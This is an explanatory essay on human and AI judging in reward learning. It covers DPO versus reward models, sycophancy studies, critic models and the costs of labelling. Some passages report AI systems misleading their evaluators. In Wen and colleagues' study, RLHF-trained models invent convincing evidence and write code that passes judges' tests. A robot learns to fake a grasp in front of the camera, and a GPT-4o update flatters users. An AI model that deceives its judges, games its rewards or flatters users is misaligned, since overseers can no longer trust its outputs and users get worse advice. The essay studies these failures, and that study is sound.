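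A judge can often avoid this difficulty by asking for evidence. The person who multiplied the primes can hand them over with the product, and the programmer can write something so simple that it obviously stops. Similarly, the judge can ask for an explanation with a yes-or-no answer. Asking for evidence works if there are good solutions with evidence the judge can follow, and if she rejects solutions whose evidence she can't follow.

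### Does a separate judge help a model learn?

If judging is easier than producing, a machine might also learn to judge from fewer examples. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by comparing two ways of training a language model on the same preferences. The one-stage method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the preferences. The two-stage method first trains a reward model on them, then uses it to judge the language model's new answers.

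Developers of the most capable models usually chose two-stage training, which earlier studies had found worked better. This is puzzling because the reward model learns only from the comparisons, so passing data through it can lose information but can't add any. The new answers don't come with new human judgements either.

Swamy and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions the extra stage makes no difference. Suppose a reward model gives three possible answers rewards of 2, 1 and 0. RL with a bonus for keeping the answers varied leads to a policy that chooses each answer y with probability

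π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Taking their logarithms gives back the original rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any comparison. Each policy therefore has a reward function built into it.

If the reward models and the policies can represent exactly the same reward functions, and training finds the best fit each time, both methods must end with the same policy. A second theorem extends this to DPO with its reference model, provided the network can represent the best policies. Similarly, one version of SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own answers, makes the same updates on average as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

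The team then ran experiments designed to match these conditions closely. Language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters learned to summarise forum posts from about 93,000 human comparisons. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used DPO with the same settings. In the two-stage version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the final summaries.

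Two stages still worked better, with a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The difference stayed roughly the same when the researchers used smaller parts of the data. The second stage even improved a model that had already been through DPO, without new human judgements.

Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations and found evidence against each being the whole story:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
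|---|---|
| Feedback on the model's own answers is more useful | That feedback came from a reward model trained on the same comparisons |
| DPO is worse at keeping the model close to its starting point | Both methods used the same means of keeping it close |
| Extra answers make training easier, even if they add no information | Nearly tripling the amount of training data barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The second stage still improved the DPO model when all the summaries in the data came from one model |
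| Reward models judge unfamiliar answers better | They did, but they also judged familiar kinds of answers better, which still needed explaining |

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* favours the *generation-verification gap* as the explanation for why reinforcement learning (RL) can outperform direct preference optimisation (DPO). The gap is the amount by which producing a good answer is harder than checking one. In a maze, for example, a policy has to know which way to turn at every point, while checking a route only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without going through a wall. A reward model might learn that simple rule from a modest number of comparisons, and RL can then work out the turns. DPO has to learn the turns directly from the comparisons.

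This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that training finds the best fit among all possible reward functions. Real training on limited data tends to find simple functions first, even in a large network. A simple reward can correspond to a complicated policy, which takes RL to find. The two-stage method therefore searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

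If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, a small network should be able to judge them. In one test, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. A much larger reward model was no better.

The team also tried to make the advantage disappear by shrinking the gap. When they asked for summaries of only two words, which need almost no planning, the second stage raised the win rate by about one point at most. Next they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person. Anyone who knows the reference well enough to calculate this score could copy it, so producing a good answer is no harder than checking one. The second stage brought no improvement here, but the model hadn't reached its limit, because another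 round of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly.

Both results fit the explanation, but each test changed more than the gap. In the test with two-word summaries, GPT-4o supplied the preferences. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict overlap with a reference it couldn't see, so it may have been inaccurate. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. If the explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish with enough data, but they had too little data to test this.

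Because both methods learn from preferences, the experiments don't show that preferences are better than demonstrations. The same reasoning also supports inverse reinforcement learning over behavioural cloning, so it is an argument for learning a reward, whether from comparisons or demonstrations.

### Another reason why separate judges do better

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the reward built into a DPO model often judges answers less accurately than a separate reward model does. They also proved that a DPO model can learn to judge answers without learning to write good ones, which contradicts the suggestion that it is less accurate because it has to learn both.

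Suppose the built-in reward has to rate every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one. This is possible even if the model's chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of no more than

exp(δ / β)

where β is the constant in DPO's reward formula. If δ and β are both 0.1, the factor is about 2.7. A model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem could therefore learn to recognise every solution and still have less than a three-in-a-billion chance of writing one.

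One test of this used *Hamiltonian cycles*, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but generally believed to be hard to find. The DPO-style model preferred a valid route to an invalid one 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it never produced a valid route itself.

Razin and colleagues blame the built-in reward's sensitivity to exact wording. In one experiment, models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the separate reward models still chose correctly every time, while the DPO-style models did so only about 2% of the time. The separate models had no consistent advantage when the subject changed, such as from general chat to maths.

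This work shows that sensitivity to wording may be another reason why separate reward models are more accurate. It doesn't show that the generation-verification gap is unreal, since the Hamiltonian cycle test is a striking example of one. Sensitivity to wording doesn't obviously explain why the reward models' advantage nearly disappeared for two-word summaries, so both causes may contribute.

### Flaws that nobody thinks to look for

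The alignment researcher John Wentworth doesn't think that checking work is generally easier than doing it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he predicts that if he researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know which features to examine, so manufacturers have little reason to improve them. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate work to AI, including alignment research.

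His examples involve different obstacles:

- A shopper wants the refrigerator that best serves her long-term values, but doesn't understand those values well enough to write a test for it.
- A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, which fails when launched. Finding out whether a particular worker did a good job would be a large project in itself.
- A contractor delivers a long computer program. Describing exactly what it should do, in a form that software can check, takes at least as much work as writing the program.

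The failed launch shows a limit to the argument about credit assignment. A judge can see that the product failed, and an RL algorithm could find which parts were responsible by trying thousands of launches, but Wentworth's company gets only one.

One commenter argued in reply to Wentworth that evaluating something should be compared with producing something equally complex. A shopper with an hour to spare can't find every defect in a refrigerator, but she can choose a far better one than she could build. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can describe a procedure for finding the perfect refrigerator either, so the example doesn't show that checking is harder than building.

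A third reply was that a good reviewer who can't follow some code will ask for an explanation or a simpler version. The dangerous case is code she wrongly believes she understands. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike accepts that people miss subtle bugs, but says it is much easier to confirm a bug that someone else, perhaps another AI model, has pointed out. But confirming one bug doesn't show that there are no others.

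Wentworth's objection applies to every way of giving a machine a goal. Someone who doesn't know what makes a refrigerator good can't write a formula for a good one or demonstrate a good choice. Comparisons at least let her react to a difference when she sees it, without first listing everything that matters.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, between judging a given answer and listing every acceptable answer. It studies models that leave acceptable answers off such lists without any sign that something is missing. But it also cites a result in the opposite direction, that models are better at writing checks for software than at telling which checks are correct.

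The objection is most serious when the goal is to train machines that surpass people. If the judge consistently overlooks a flaw, more comparisons won't teach the machine to avoid it, and the machine may even learn to deceive her.

### Measuring the gap in language models

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes gaps in factual knowledge, computation and aesthetic judgement. Researchers have recently measured examples of each.

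Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The training text stated the facts but included no questions about them. Every model learned to recognise a correct statement before it could supply the answer. The gap generally closed with more training, but it reopened when the models trained on unrelated facts, because their ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

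The same pattern appeared in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, and Alice is right. Checking both claims gives these results:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| The model accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% |
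| It accepts only Bob's | 0.20 × 0.12 = 2% |
| It accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 = 10% |
| It rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 = 18% |

Part of the difference comes from the form of the question. Random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but rarely produces the correct basketball score. Davidson and colleagues correct for guessing in their main measure.

The models also had a weakness as judges. After further training that replaced an old fact with a new one, they gave the new answer when asked but accepted both answers as correct. Nothing in the training text indicated that the old answer was now wrong.

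*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on difficult, open-ended maths problems. Each model checked its own solutions step by step, and human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

This is encouraging, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. If only 40% of a model's steps are right, it could score 60% as a judge by calling every step wrong. If 80% are right, it would have to score above 80% to show that it can tell good steps from bad, because it could score 80% by calling every step right.

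For aesthetic judgement, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, avoided this problem by measuring whether a model's judgement improves its own work. The model wrote N stories for the same prompt and compared every pair, which takes 28 comparisons for eight stories. It then selected the story that won most often. The gap is

V(N) − G

where V(N) is the average quality of the selected story and G is the average quality of a single attempt. Choosing at random would give a gap of zero.

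In tests with two open models, the gap was positive even when the model chose between just two stories. It grew with the number of stories and was wider for the larger model. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, decided which stories counted as better, so these results partly reflect agreement between two AI judges.

A judge doesn't have to be very accurate for this kind of selection to help. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives the expected improvement from choosing the best of N answers as

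gain = ρ × E[max of N]

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, and E[max of N] is how far the best of N answers lies above the average. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 answers is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 would select one about 1.25 standard deviations above it, half the improvement a perfect judge would achieve.

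Selecting from a fixed set of answers demands less of a judge than training a model on the judge's verdicts, because fixed answers don't adapt to the judge's mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that a reliable check has to be accurate, take much less work than producing an answer, and resist a model trained to exploit it. So far, it says, checks meet all three conditions only in formal fields, such as mathematical proofs, programs that can be run, and games with fixed rules. Human judges and reward models fail the third condition if a model is trained hard enough against them.

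Motwani and colleagues trained a story-writing model with an AI judge and a fixed list of criteria. The judge's scores rose almost to the maximum, but the stories didn't consistently improve in separate tests against the original model's. They then had a frozen copy of the original model compare pairs of stories, and added a new criterion every 100 training steps. The stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred them to the original model's stories 70.5% of the time.

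## Can people without expertise judge well enough, and what if nobody can?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the contractors who judged the standard tasks received only a sentence or two of explanation. They compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task, spending an average of three to five seconds on each pair. Before judging an Atari game, they also had to play it for five minutes, because it is often unclear from short clips what a game is about.

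To measure how much the contractors' mistakes hurt training, Christiano and colleagues repeated it with labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the simulated robots, 700 human labels worked as well as between 350 and 700 of the program's labels, depending on the task. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked as well as the same number of program labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program labels. Poor judgement may not explain all of the gap. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, so their labels could bunch together in one part of a game.

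The results were much worse in Qbert, where the player has to change the colour of blocks without jumping off the side or running into enemies. An agent trained on human labels never cleared the first level, but one trained on error-free labels eventually played nearly as well as an agent trained on the real score. Short clips can therefore teach the game if the labels are right.

The contractors did better than the program on two tasks. One was Ant, in which a four-legged robot has to move to the right. The contractors' instructions put standing upright first, which helped the robot learn. The task's own reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The other task was Enduro, where the contractors rewarded progress towards passing a car and the program did not.

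These results support the claim that non-experts can teach an agent, at least when they can see what matters and someone has told them what to look for. On the Ant task, the researchers who wrote the instructions supplied part of the expertise.

### When judges make the same mistake

Occasional wrong answers mostly make training slower. Suppose each person has a 70% chance of choosing the better of two clips. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of 25 people will be right about 98% of the time. But if a flaw in the worse clip leads 70% of people to choose it, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and asking more people will make the wrong answer look more certain.

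OpenAI described a flaw of this kind in 2017. A robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Everyone watching saw the same flat picture, so extra judges would probably have made the same mistake. Adding thick white lines to the scene made depth easier to see and solved the problem, but the researchers had to notice it first.

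Agreement between judges can therefore be misleading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether programs written by a language model were correct. Two people's verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63, but people's verdicts correlated with the truth at only 0.49. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, their verdicts would have correlated with each other at only about 0.49², or 0.24. They agreed much more than that because they tended to misjudge the same programs.

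In general conversation, we can roughly gauge how consistent labellers are by how well a model predicts which answer they will choose. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) cites a large reward model that was right about 72% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where guessing would be right half the time. Its errors could reflect careless labels, differences in taste or the model's own limits.

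### Wrong answers that people believe

Wen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a language model's mistakes harder to spot. They used one small model, with about 7 billion parameters, for each of two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote Python code. People judged each model's work before and after RLHF.

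Thirty-five native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the answers in the reading task, with three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code and write their own tests. All the judges earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

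The team trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The programming reward was a fixed check that gave a point to any program that passed the two simplest unit tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

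| | Reading, trained on verdicts | Reading, trained on Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers that judges accepted | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the models were trained with RLHF on human verdicts, their answers were barely more accurate, but judges accepted them more often. On the reading task, the judges' accuracy was then worse than chance.

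The judges had done little better than chance before RLHF too. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes, so the experiment is mainly evidence about hurried judges. But hurry can't be the whole explanation, because the first reward model was based on verdicts from people with no time limit, and a model trained on those verdicts still became more misleading.

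After RLHF, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programming model's code became harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests. Its wrong programs had typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but after RLHF they could pass all of them. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

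As a control, the team rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. Those models got better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The Arena result is the strongest evidence against RLHF, because Arena votes are a common source of human preferences. The programming result is weaker evidence, because the reward there was a hand-written imitation of human judges. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the judges' skill or time, so they couldn't say how much the results would improve with better judges.

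### Flattery learned from approval

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

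The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reaction.

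The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later called the launch "the wrong call". A few experts had noticed something that the users' approval had hidden. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so we can't tell from this incident how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed.

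Sharma and colleagues had already tested whether people reward flattery when they compare answers. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data and used GPT-4 to label them on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. With the other features held equal, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

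They also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote two replies to each, one that agreed persuasively and one that explained the mistake. Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained on both human and AI judgements, preferred the flattering reply for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the alternative was a correction without an explanation, it preferred flattery 95% of the time. The test was severe because the team had picked each flattering reply from 4,096 attempts.

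Agreeing with a user isn't always a fault, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases in three collections of human comparisons. They measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one:

| Collection | All claims | Users' mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
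|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In Community Alignment, a project that collects diverse values from people in five countries, judges slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the user was wrong in this way. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, they strongly preferred the more agreeable one. The prompts also differed, so the instructions and choice of judges may not explain the whole gap. Still, a general human taste for flattery would have shown up in all three.

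### How training magnifies a small bias

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect on a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens. In the simplest case, the model has one answer that agrees with a user's false claim and one that corrects it. RLHF changes the odds of agreeing to

new odds = old odds × exp(k × gap)

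where gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and k is how hard training pushes towards high reward. If 60% of judges prefer the agreeing answer, the Bradley-Terry formula makes the gap log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. For a model that agrees 20% of the time before training, the results are:

| Strength of training (k) | Agrees, if 60% of judges prefer agreement | Agrees, if 60% of judges prefer correction |
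|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Training magnifies the judges' leaning in either direction, so RLHF can also reduce sycophancy when they favour correction. To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the team then chose the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

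One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the proposal's example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep the model at 20%. But training would need a detector that recognises agreement with false claims and stays accurate while a model learns to get around it. The researchers haven't yet trained a model this way.

The newest evidence suggests that preferences aren't the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One model's biggest increase on a test of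 agreeing with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later stage of RL with verifiable rewards.

These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Many of the demonstrations were written by stronger models that had been through preference training, so human approval may have affected the results indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace this. But their results make sycophancy a weaker reason to favour demonstrations over comparisons, because models also learn flattery by copying flattering answers.

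### Paying for better judges

Chatbot developers now collect preference data very differently than in 2017. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF that describes the field as of 2026. The developer and a data company agree on detailed instructions that set priorities and cover unusual cases. Labels for mathematics and code are in such demand that developers have to book them weeks ahead. A small contract might last six weeks and cost about $500,000. The developer usually discards more data from the early batches than from the later ones.

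Developers need people who know mathematics or programming to judge difficult work in those fields, and professional labellers may not be specialists in either. This narrows the 2017 claim about non-experts. Ordinary users are still the best judges of which joke they find funnier or which tone they prefer. But someone who can't follow a proof has to judge it by how convincing it looks, and a model can learn to write proofs that look convincing even when they're wrong.

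Hiring specialists also gives up part of the advantage preferences have over demonstrations, because someone who can judge a difficult proof can often write one, although judging may take less time. Expertise doesn't fully protect against mistakes either. In Wen's study, students experienced in Python still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF.

Lambert also warns about biases that the instructions to labellers often don't cover, such as a preference for long answers, particular formatting or a strong opening. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who judge answers to their own questions reward agreement more, because they may share the misconception in the question. One possible safeguard is to have different people write the prompts and judge the answers. But judges can still reward a misconception they don't share, because an answer that supports the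 user can seem kinder. Separating the roles is also impractical for long conversations, because the person asking has to choose an answer before the conversation can continue.

### Using machines to help people judge

Some work is too large or unfamiliar for even a specialist to judge alone. Leike and colleagues gave the examples of a company's computer network and a new gene released into an ecosystem, whose effects may take years to appear. They proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones. Their example of an agent that writes fantasy novels would work like this:

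1. Developers use RLHF to train helpers for narrow jobs, such as summarising a plot, checking grammar or describing how a character develops. People can judge this work themselves.
2. A new agent writes novels. A person judges them using the helpers' reports, without having to read every page.
3. A reward model learns from those judgements, and the novelist trains on its scores.
4. Agents trained in this way help people judge the next, harder task.

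The method only makes progress if each helper's job is easier than the task it helps to judge. The helpers also have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot is original, the novelist could learn to copy famous books. Leike and colleagues suggested training another agent to point out what the list of checks leaves out.

They left open whether mistakes would build up from one round to the next. If each new generation of helpers caught only 90% of the flaws the previous one would have caught, the share still caught after five generations would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. Having several helpers check one another might prevent this, but people would find a slow decline hard to notice because they rely more on the helpers at every step.

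The simplest helper is a *critic*, a model that looks for faults in another model's work. For example, one model writes a program, another looks for its worst fault, and a person only has to decide whether that fault is real. Leike and colleagues compared this to a statement in logic of the form "there is a plan that survives every objection". If a good critic finds no serious fault, that is evidence that there isn't one.

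*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes critics of this kind that OpenAI built for code. The critics were language models trained by RLHF to write comments pointing out problems in a program. On code with naturally occurring bugs written by a language model, the critics' comments were preferred to people's in 63% of comparisons. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

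The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human labellers had rated "flawless". Most of those tasks didn't involve code, the area the critics had trained on. The result supports using critics, but it is also further evidence that people miss a lot without help.

The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The people therefore helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, so a bug the critic missed was likely to get past the team.

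Training critics on human approval could also recreate the original problem, because people comparing critiques may prefer a convincing complaint about an imaginary bug. Wen and colleagues pointed out that most research on helping judges hadn't tested the helpers on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

A newer experiment suggests that an AI judge's instructions can introduce biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They then trained a small Llama model with judges whose scoring rules either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with emphasis gave in to users inappropriately about three percentage points more often. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The effect of the 20 values was modest, but most developers would be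 happy to include such values in a judge's instructions.

Nobody can directly measure how well these methods work on tasks that are beyond everyone, because there is no trusted answer to compare with. Researchers instead take questions with known answers, give people too little time or information to judge them, and see whether a helper makes up for it. Sharma's crowd workers couldn't use the internet, and Wen's readers had only three minutes. This test can show that a helper fails, but one that passes might still fail on harder tasks, where it could make mistakes that nobody has learned to recognise.

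## How much human feedback does it take?

Even a good judge can't watch everything an agent does. In the 2017 Atari experiments each agent trained for 50 million steps, which is about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. Paying someone the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour to watch all of it would cost about $6,700 for a single game.

A reward model removes most of this work because it can learn from some comparisons and then score all the other steps in the person's place. The Atari contractors made about 5,500 comparisons per game, each between two clips of 25 steps, so they saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the training.

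The two versions of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* give different figures for the share of the agent's interactions that received human feedback. One abstract gives less than 1%, while the conference version gives about 0.1%. Neither abstract explains the calculation, but the Atari numbers fit the first figure better. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons of two 1.5-second clips, which add up to 45 minutes of behaviour, or about 1% of the robot's 70 hours of practice.

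A learned reward function saves human time because it can score millions of steps without further feedback, whether it was learned from comparisons or, through inverse reinforcement learning, from demonstrations. To save more human effort than demonstrations, comparisons must produce an equally good reward function from less human work.

People also can't do all the judging in advance. In 2017 the labeling rate fell by about half each time training steps doubled, so the agent needed roughly as many new labels between 10 and 20 million steps as between 20 and 40 million. When the team collected every label at the start instead, the reward model learned only part of the goal. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and their rallies went on indefinitely.

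### What the labels achieved in 2017

Christiano and colleagues compared agents that learned from labels with agents that trained on each task's true reward. Some labels came from people and others from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

| Task | Source of labels | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | People (700 labels) | Nearly as good |
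| The same robot tasks | Program (1,400 labels) | Slightly better |
| Pong and BeamRider | Program (3,300 labels) | As good or close |
| Seaquest | Program | Close in the end, but slower to learn |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | Program | Worse, though the agents improved substantially |
| Qbert | People (5,500 labels) | Much worse |
| Enduro | People (5,500 labels) | Better than the same kind of RL |

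Surprisingly, training on a reward learned from 1,400 labels could beat training on the true reward the labels were based on. The team attributes this to the learned reward being slightly better *shaped*, because it gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. However, training on learned rewards was less stable, and results varied more from run to run.

The robot results are weak evidence of how many labels a complicated goal needs, because the true rewards for those tasks were all simple formulas, with nothing more complex than squares and products of the robot's readings. The team acknowledged that a simpler method could have learned these rewards. The backflip, which had no ready-made reward, is a better guide, but it is only one behaviour.

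The team estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the minimum wage, while a day of computing cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Halving the labels would have saved $18 of the $61 total.

That sum depends on contractors who could answer in three to five seconds and needed no special skill. It also leaves out the time researchers spent writing instructions and managing the contractors.

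### How much a single comparison tells

One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the reward model already gives one clip a probability p of winning, the answer carries on average

H(p) = − p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, but only 0.47 when p is 0.9 and 0.08 when p is 0.99. A question with a predictable answer is therefore mostly a waste of the judge's time.

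Mistakes reduce the information further. If both answers are equally likely and the judge is wrong with probability e, each answer carries 1 − H(e) bits about which clip is better. A judge who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits per answer, and one who is right 70% of the time provides 0.12. About eight answers from the second judge carry as much information as one from a judge who is never wrong.

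The 900 comparisons used to teach the backflip carried at most one bit each, for a total of 900 bits, or about as much as 112 characters of plain text. This was enough because the labels only had to convey the goal. The robot learned how to move its joints by practicing without human attention.

A demonstration can carry more information than a preference because the demonstrator chooses from everything the robot could have done. If a task has ten steps and four possible actions at each, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible demonstrations, so picking one can convey up to 20 bits. Much of that information may be irrelevant to the goal, such as whether the person went left or right around a table when either would do.

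*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes comparisons as more accurate than demonstrations but less informative. Inverse reinforcement learning works best with demonstrations from varied surroundings, and setting up several physical workspaces takes time and money. A comparison is easier to give, but it covers only two behaviours.

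People can give more information at once by ranking several behaviours. Palan and colleagues showed people three trajectories and asked for a full ranking. Picking the best of three conveys up to 1.6 bits, while ranking all three conveys up to 2.6, since there are six possible orders. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that experts gave 86.7% more preferences with an interface for comparing groups of behaviours than with one that showed pairs. But counting preferences exaggerates the benefit. Ranking four clips produces six pairs, but because there are only 24 possible orders, it conveys at most 4.6 bits rather than six.

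Demonstrations aren't always more informative than comparisons. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) constructs an environment where changing a few settings changes which kind of feedback is more informative. As an invented example, suppose a robot has to learn which of two goals a person has. One action is worth 3 under the first goal and −3 under the second, another is worth the reverse, and 100 other actions are worth 0 under both. If people choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(reward), as in the Bradley-Terry model, a demonstrator picks one of the 100 uninformative actions 83% of the time, so her demonstration conveys only about 0.16 bits on average. If she is asked to choose between the two informative actions instead, she picks the right one 99.8% of the time, which conveys about 0.97 bits.

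The comparison does better because it removes the irrelevant options, but a person or program first has to identify which two actions to show her.

### What each label costs

Published prices for language-model labels vary widely. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) puts a human demonstration at $0.50 to $1.00 and a human comparison at $0.67. The $0.67 comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which calculated it from Google Cloud's price list, though *Balancing the Budget* treats it as what an earlier team had spent. Google Cloud charged about $0.11 for every 50 words an annotator classified, and a comparison of two summaries involved 304 words on average.

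*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes reward models trained on a very large set of comparisons, reports the cost of its own annotation, in which fewer than 20 trained annotators spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a much higher price for 2026.

| Type of label | Estimated price |
|---|---|
| Human comparison of Atari clips, 2017 | Less than $0.01 |
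| Human comparison of summaries, 2023 | $0.67 |
| Human comparison by trained annotators, 2025 | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| Human comparison for language models, 2026 | $1 to more than $10 |
| Human demonstration for language models, 2021 | $0.50 to $1.00 |
| AI comparison of summaries, 2023 | $0.06 |
| AI comparison, 2026 | Less than $0.01 |

A human comparison in 2026 therefore costs at least a hundred times as much as one in 2017. Both the wages and the work have changed. Anyone can see in a few seconds which car is closer to overtaking, but comparing two long answers about tax law requires reading both and knowing the subject well.

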